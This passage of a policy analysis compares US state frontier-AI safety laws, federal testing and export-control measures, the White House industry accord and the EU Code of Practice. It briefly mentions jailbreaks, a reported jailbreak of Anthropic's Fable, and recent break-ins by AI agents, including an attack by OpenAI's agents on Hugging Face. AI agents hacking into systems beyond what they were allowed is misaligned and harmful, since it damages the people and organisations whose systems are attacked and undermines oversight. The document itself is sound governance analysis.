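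The audit checks compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties, so a company that promises little can still pass easily. The act gives the state emergency agency and the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", so they would presumably need a subpoena to see anything redacted.

### The enacted laws compared

The table follows the statutes, except that California's gives no start date, because ordinary California statutes take effect on the following 1 January.

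| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds; model must have some link to New York; academic research at accredited colleges is exempt | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
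| Risk from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety-risk staff; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Similar to California, with wider cover under general law |
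| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
| State office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty, in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
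| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Secondary sources get some of this wrong. The Illinois act delays the framework and the audit but not transparency reporting, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* wrongly says starts in 2028. A developer releasing a model in Illinois in 2027 must therefore publish a transparency report, although it will not yet have an Illinois framework to report against. In New York, the State Senate's text of the amending act provides only for civil penalties, but Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists court orders among the attorney general's remedies.

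Gluck also doubts that "handles" differs much in practice from "approaches", and is probably right. The words "in detail" may matter more. If a company wrote only a short paragraph saying that it seldom uses outside testers, New York's attorney general would have a much better argument than California's that this was not detailed enough.

New York's office can also write regulations, while California's has only a narrow power to do so for incident reporting. New York's office may consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as information on what happened after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore become stricter than California without another vote in the legislature.

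California's special whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on the state's older whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Illinois has similar special protections, but it also amended its general whistleblower statute to protect from retaliation any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York may have left out whistleblower protections because its existing employment law already provides some.

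### A developer near the thresholds

Suppose a company earns $480 million in 2026, trains a model with 9.7 × 10^25 operations (3% below the compute threshold), and has no plans to train it further. None of the three laws would apply to the company, even if it had earned $48 billion.

In spring 2027 the company changes its mind and puts the model through reinforcement learning, which takes another 5 × 10^24 operations. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26, so the company has become a frontier developer. When it deploys the new version it must publish a basic transparency report, giving such things as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois forbid it to retaliate against its safety staff. It does not need a safety framework, and the main penalty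 clauses do not reach it. (If it had intended the extra training from the start, it would have been a frontier developer as soon as the first run began.)

The company's sales for 2027 are $510 million. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states and must publish a framework on its website. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and send all three states summaries of the risks from internal use. Its audit duty in Illinois begins 90 days later, at the end of March. If its sales had been $495 million, it would have kept the lighter duties for another year, even with the same model.

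The revenue test counts affiliates, so an acquisition could immediately change the company's status. If a group with $2 billion in revenue the previous year took control of the company, the company would become a large frontier developer, even if its own revenue had been only $50 million.

### Whether a patchwork has appeared

Opponents of state regulation had warned that developers would face a patchwork of conflicting laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer argued in February 2026 that this had not happened for frontier AI. Lawyers disagreed over whether Illinois's act changed this. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine emphasises that the three states share a core template, while in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say the act adds to an emerging patchwork.

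The differences between the state laws create modest extra work for a company's compliance staff, who must register the company in two states, arrange one audit and meet the shorter New York and Illinois deadlines for reporting incidents. The laws don't conflict, so a company that follows the strictest version of each duty will comply with all of them. Cities are unlikely to add further requirements, because Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California's act overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The enacted laws therefore support Phillips-Robins and Singer's side of the argument.

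The bills pending in other legislatures were less uniform. Phillips-Robins and Singer point to transparency bills in Michigan and Utah that overlap with SB 53. A 2025 Massachusetts bill instead drew on SB 1047, including its shutdown requirement. Neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had enacted its bill by December 2026.

California, which wrote the common text, also poses the bigger challenge to it. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the state's new session, legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Two of them would go far beyond the provisions New York and Illinois copied.

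AB 1 would turn SB 53 into a system of direct supervision. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside the large developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state could therefore decide when to use the kind of off switch that SB 1047 would have made companies build.

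AB 1 would also change who is covered, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, regardless of its sales. The company in the example would have been a frontier developer from its first training run, and very probably a large one. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could no longer avoid the main duties.

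SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, is meant to control the pace of AI development. It mainly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human involvement. Developers would publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide their computing power among research and development, risk reduction, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share going to frontier research and development, require a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. SB 27 would regulate how developers use computing power, whereas SB 1047 tried to regulate it through the companies that rent it out.

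Supporters argue that recent events show disclosure is no longer enough. Bauer-Kahan notes that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting, so much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose it. Becker blames a race in which companies move faster than their own safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, made a similar point at the launch of SB 27, saying that companies skip basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. If he is right, publishing frameworks will not fix the problem, because every company can see that its rivals are skipping the same practices.

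The bills have influential supporters. Attorney General Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is sponsoring both, as are Encode and Secure AI Project, two of the three groups that the California Legislature lists as sources of SB 53. Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, support new rules, though that does not commit Becerra to signing these bills. Mowshowitz also lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who have spoken in support of one or both bills, but their employers may take a different view.

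Critics have had little time to respond, and their objections to SB 27 look stronger than those to AB 1. Mowshowitz expects opponents to call both bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies from competition. He rejects this because the main burdens would fall on those companies. He supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed a bill like it a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. The OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about capping research as a fraction of a company's computing power. One problem is that a 30% cap would let a company with three times its rival's computing power do three times as much research, however dangerous that research is. The state would also have to decide what counts as research, when the same model may both serve customers and write training code.

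A more general argument also favors staying with SB 53's approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report on the three enacted laws, argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. A compute cap written in 2027 could well be outdated by 2029. This objection applies less to AB 1, because evaluators inside a company can change their questions as its models change. But someone still has to find enough qualified evaluators and decide what would justify an order to stop.

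If either bill passes, the three states' laws will begin to diverge. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's wording, but their statutes will not change when California's does. New York would still apply its duties from 10^26 operations, while California would apply its own from 10^25. A developer could still obey all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty, so they would not form the contradictory patchwork that opponents of state regulation predicted. California would set much of the standard that developers follow everywhere, since a California order to stop training a model would also delay it for users in New York and Illinois. Newsweek notes that parts of the proposals could also conflict with the draft Great American AI Act in Congress.

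## Federal standards without a federal statute

While Congress debates what should happen to state laws like California's, the executive branch influences how developers test and release their models. Since 2024 it has used testing agreements, an executive order on early access to models, an export-control directive against Anthropic, and the White House accord. Only the export-control directive carried a threat of punishment. It lasted 18 days, but it showed other developers what the government might do if they didn't cooperate.

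### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It made agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

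Under these agreements, developers give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI can test them again afterwards. Developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a chatbot refuses to help attack a power company, testers learn little about how well it could have helped. Without the safeguards, they can see what a criminal would gain by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak, a way of getting round its refusals.

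CAISI had produced more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. CAISI cannot block a release, and developers can legally decline to hand over a model.

The findings can still have consequences, because a developer that cooperates with CAISI may be giving evidence to the Commerce Department, which can restrict its model. In July 2026, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models. He replied that assessment happens elsewhere in the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

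### The June 2026 order on early access

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the White House considered a tougher approach. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would let companies release risky models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order President Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compares it with a leaked draft and finds one major difference, a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

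The text reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". State laws use training compute instead. Under the federal test, a fairly small model with exceptional hacking skills could be covered, while a huge one without them might not be. Developers can calculate their own training compute, but they have to ask the government whether a model meets the classified threshold.

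The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can use the model to strengthen their defences.

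Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. S&P Global instead places them before public release.

A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order, which expressly does not authorise a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permit system. Trump could not have created one by order alone, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order voluntary only "in form", given the NSA's classified tests and the government-managed review period. Companies also benefit from joining because they get a say in who receives early access and hear about the government's concerns before a launch.

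Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. They ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted the government to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. One of their arguments, about competition, was that smaller developers and those that publish their models openly cannot prepare for the review if only the largest companies have seen the terms.

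### The export-control directive against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any "foreign person" access to Mythos or Fable. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. The requirement therefore covered foreign persons living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

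Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had warned the government about a jailbreak and that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government gave no public reasons when it acted, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

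On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, the temporary controls had led Anthropic to make a further voluntary commitment. According to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models.

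The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that could help foreign military intelligence.

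Lutnick went beyond earlier practice by treating the model itself as a controlled item and remote use of it as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. Harvard Law Review also doubts that the existing rules fit.

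Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Lutnick has withdrawn it, a court may never decide whether he had the authority to issue it.

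The main attraction of such letters is their speed. Kessler said that the department did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. If a model were about to help a hostile state attack hospitals, a process that took months would be too slow. But that speed also lets a single department shut down a product worldwide before anyone else has checked the department's reasoning.

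### The four layers of the White House accord

The accord of 29 September covers much more of a company's work than the early-access framework, but is looser. Its six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place). They only partly overlap with the five companies that have announced CAISI agreements, which include Microsoft but not Meta or Nvidia.

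According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Company controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a response to recent break-ins by AI agents.
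2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent board committee.** Directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that problems get fixed.

This closely resembles how listed American companies handle their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the company and a board committee oversees the process. But an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, while the accord contains no provisions on penalties.

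Suppose an external auditor finds that a developer's monitoring software misses half of what its AI agents do. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make management fix the software. If the directors postpone the repair until after a product launch, they break the company's promise, but none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, a task they may pass to a planned industry body. They accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations.

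### The task force and its deadlines

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord, while Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report incidents. Trump said the task force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

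The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not specify how they would respond to one. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

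The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on some:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance, in the wording that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

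These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't, but they require little of the audit itself. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would presumably use. Because these standards are internal, two companies could both meet the January deadline with very different rules.

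### The accord and the state laws compared

| Duty | White House accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Any developer above the compute threshold; main duties also depend on revenue |
| Safety framework | None required; companies announce a roadmap for technical controls | Large developers write, publish and follow one |
| Controls on models | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Describe safeguards in the framework, then follow it |
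| Internal checks | A dedicated team | Describe internal governance; no particular team required |
| Outside audit | All signatories hire an auditor; no completion date | Yearly in Illinois from 2028; optional in California and New York |
| Board oversight | An independent committee | No committee required |
| Report with each new model | Not in the four layers | Required in all three states |
| Incident reports | Not in the four layers; task force plans a separate system | Required in all three states |
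| Whistleblower protection | Not in the four layers | In the California and Illinois acts |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

The board committee is the accord's clearest addition to state law, since no state specifies which directors must oversee safety or whose reports they must read. The accord also brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and extends audits to all signatories, regardless of revenue.

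The audits may also differ in substance. The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, while the accord's auditor checks whether the controls work. Checking the controls is better if the company's framework is weak, but it is harder without agreed tests. Illinois has stronger rules on independence and publication.

The accord also has no minimum level of harm. Its signatories should stop their models from gaining unintended access to any system, so it covers break-ins too small to count as catastrophic risks under state law.

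The accord's controls and internal checks largely repeat what state frameworks already have to describe. It leaves out most of the material that would let outsiders judge the results, such as a published framework and a report with each new model. States will usually require these from signatories that train frontier models anyway, so for the public the accord works best as a supplement to state law.

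State law could make parts of the accord enforceable, because a large developer that copies its White House promises into its published framework must then keep them. A cautious company might therefore leave them out.

### Self-policing or a licensing system

Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the signing, the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

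The documents support this reading. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the June order rules out licensing. Semafor still described the accord as "nonbinding" when it reported the December dates, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force's demands are also modest. The companies write their own minimum standards, which a government that wanted to control them closely would be unlikely to allow.

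The case for a licensing system rests on what officials did in June and July. On the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

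*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was hardly voluntary. Kessler's testimony strengthens this argument, because he described a programme that is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

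Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute reaches the same conclusion in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He opposes formal licensing but thinks this version may be worse. A formal regulator would have to work from criteria set by law, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately, and other developers still could not tell what had made Fable dangerous or safe again.

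The evidence for this reading is strong, but it comes from only two companies over about four weeks and concerns models with unusual hacking abilities. Since the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether later releases needed the same approval. No one has shown that the government would use export controls against a company merely for missing one of the accord's deadlines. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government handled the release of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, but "self-policing" fits the accord better, at least until a signatory breaks it.

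Neither critic argues that the government should have no power to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. Londoño also wants Congress to set clear limits. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

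## What the shared baseline contains and why it arose

By the time six companies signed the White House accord, state lawmakers, European officials and the companies themselves had written several sets of rules for frontier AI. CSIS measured how alike they were by comparing nine texts, with a cut-off of June 2026. Six are state bills: the three that became law, SB 1047, and the pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal Anthropic published in 2025. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over the frameworks that Google and OpenAI apply to themselves because Anthropic had addressed it to legislators.

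For each duty, the researchers noted which texts included it and how the terms differed. Their results therefore show what lawmakers and companies were willing to write down, but not how strict the duties are in practice.

### The duties in the baseline

Under all nine texts, a developer has to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- publish the framework, though possibly in redacted or summarised form;
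- assess what dangerous things its models could do;
- take measures to reduce those risks.

Other duties are nearly as common. Eight of the nine texts cover security, such as protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic's proposal does not, which surprised CSIS because the weights are so valuable to a developer. Seven texts, all except the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act, protect whistleblowers. The EU Code and most of the state bills require developers to report serious incidents, though Michigan's bill would let them decide whether and how to do so.

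The agreement on this baseline is less impressive than it would be among nine separate groups, because New York and Illinois built their laws on California's, and the same senator wrote SB 53 and SB 1047. It is closer to agreement among four or five groups, some of which were talking to each other.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act sets only broad duties for developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused to in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

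A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a framework and gives the full text to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. For each model, it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. It then tests the model and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced that risk. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model it releases, explaining how it reached its decision.

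A company must involve outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, is among the researchers who insist that companies should not "grade their own homework".

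CSIS counts publication among the duties common to all nine texts, but the Code's requirement is weaker. Companies must publish only a summary, and only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. The European public may therefore see less of a company's reasoning than the Californian public does, although European officials can see more of it than Californian officials can.

### Where the texts differ

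CSIS finds agreement on how to govern a model but disagreement on what to govern. The table covers the texts in force or due to take effect, plus the White House accord.

| | Three state laws | EU Code | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers above the compute threshold; Illinois also sets rules for auditors | Signatories, though the AI Act binds other providers too | Twenty signatories | Six signatories |
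| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25, or smaller models that EU officials designate | Frontier models, with no number | Frontier models, with no number in the four layers |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights | Severe risks that each company identifies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking |
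| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Significant effects, with no number | Each company's own threshold | No minimum |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028; optional elsewhere | Required, with two exceptions | Where appropriate | Required |
| Must a developer hold back a model it finds too dangerous? | No | Yes | Yes | Not in the four layers |

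The compute threshold strongly affects how many models a law covers. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's main duties would therefore apply to about six times as many of the listed models as the state laws. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch AI can count only models whose training compute it can estimate.

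Neither threshold covers a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous. Michigan's bill would instead apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and more than $100 million across their models in the past year. CSIS suspects the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act named distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That provision would have missed small models made in other ways, and lawmakers removed it. The EU's power to designate individual models is more flexible because officials don't have to predict which technique will produce the next cheap, dangerous model.

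CSIS overstates how much the state laws and the EU rules differ in the size of harm they cover. It compares the states' definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the risks a framework must address, with the EU's list of serious incidents, which a company must report and which includes a single death. The closer EU equivalent is "systemic risk" in the AI Act, which covers significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely. This is still much broader than the state definition because it requires no minimum number of casualties.

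### Testing the White House accord

The signed document contains only part of the baseline. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The four layers include neither a safety framework nor its publication. They partly cover risk assessment, because companies will "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas such as biosecurity. This monitoring could reveal a dangerous ability, but companies need not decide beforehand what level of danger would be unacceptable. The layers also partly cover risk mitigation, since an internal team must make sure that "any issues are remediated". They do not mention model weights, whistleblowers or incident reports.

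On the other hand, the accord requires outside evaluation, the measure on which CSIS found the least agreement among the state bills.

### Why the texts overlap

There are four main explanations for the baseline. The same people may have worked on all the texts, states may have copied whichever version had the fewest opponents, Europe may have exported its rules, or lawmakers may have written down what companies were already doing. All four would produce similar texts, so similarity alone cannot show which explanation is right. The more useful evidence is which rules came first, which details passed from one text to another, and which proposals failed.

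**The same people worked on many of these rules**, which is the explanation CSIS favours. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and began working on the EU Code shortly after Newsom vetoed the bill. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency working group and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Many of the same civil-society groups worked on both the Code and the state bills, some with money from the same philanthropists. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied or advised on nearly all of the rules.

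More recent evidence supports this. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives companies' reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Two other contributors, Scott Singer and Stephen Clare, also worked on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. Both reports describe, in nearly the same words, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but those that wait may leave people unprotected.

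These connections help explain how similar ideas appeared in Sacramento and Brussels within about two years, but not which ideas became law. Although Newsom's experts recommended outside evaluation and Bengio argued for it in Europe, California dropped it from SB 53.

States copied from one another. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in July that, after the fight over SB 1047, several state bills had moved away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect": once one moderate version had succeeded, other legislatures moved towards it. New York and Illinois both adopted two of SB 53's changes, which supports this view. SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include loss of control among the catastrophic risks, and it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

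Both changes widened the range of risks that companies had to consider, which also shows that the states were not simply removing whatever companies disliked. Legislators seem to have kept most of California's text unchanged. But copying between states cannot explain why the baseline also appears in the EU Code or in the Seoul commitments, which came more than a year before SB 53.

**European influence.** Lawyers call the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in Europe have to follow its rules, and may find it easier to follow them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules. CSIS doubts that this happened with frontier AI, and the dates support that doubt. President Biden's executive order, with its 10^26 threshold, came in October 2023, eight months before the EU enacted the AI Act. CSIS reports that European negotiators used the order as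 a benchmark.

None of the enacted American state laws has the 10^25 threshold or the duty to consider large-scale manipulation, distinctively European features that one would also expect to find if the states had copied Europe. Europe may still make companies' practices more alike, though this would not explain why the laws are similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. It uses this to argue that three states could set national policy, but the same reasoning applies to the EU.

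**Existing company practice.** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its first Preparedness Framework that December, before any of the nine texts. The Seoul commitments spread the idea of such policies to more companies, and the legislators behind SB 53 said they were building on industry practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a few jurisdictions as "beginning to formalise some practices". CSIS likewise finds that the approaches that became law were those that mirrored what the industry already did.

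This explanation does not account for why no state has kept a duty in its law to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Companies had promised this in Seoul, so it was also industry practice, at least on paper. CSIS thinks such provisions probably failed because the industry opposed them and lawmakers worried about being too prescriptive.

The evidence suggests that the four core duties came from company practice and that the state laws share wording because their drafters copied existing text. The shared network of experts and campaigners probably helped bring these duties from companies to governments, and added others that companies had not emphasised, such as whistleblower protection. European influence on the American texts appears to have been the weakest factor.

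The accord helps test this conclusion. The same companies signed it, but academics and civil-society groups were apparently much less involved in it than in the Code or the state bills, and it does not call for a public framework. This suggests that companies did not insist on publication when nobody else pressed for it. But the evidence is limited because the accord is only two pages long and most of its signatories must already publish frameworks in California. Early drafts and records of private lobbying would provide more evidence.

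### Agreement on duties and agreement on safety

CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" of what the various parties would accept. A duty can appear in every text only if even the most reluctant party will accept it. On this view, the baseline reflects what companies and governments could agree on, which may be far less than safety requires.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, show how little the four duties guarantee. They have equally capable models, and both worry that criminals could use their models to break into hospital computers.

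In its framework, Alder promises to have outside security specialists spend six weeks testing a version of the model without safeguards. If the model breaks into more than 5% of the test networks, Alder will offer it only to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Birch promises in its framework that its own staff will test the finished model on a set of public hacking puzzles. Birch will restrict the model if its chief executive considers the results "severe", and will otherwise train it to refuse obviously criminal requests.

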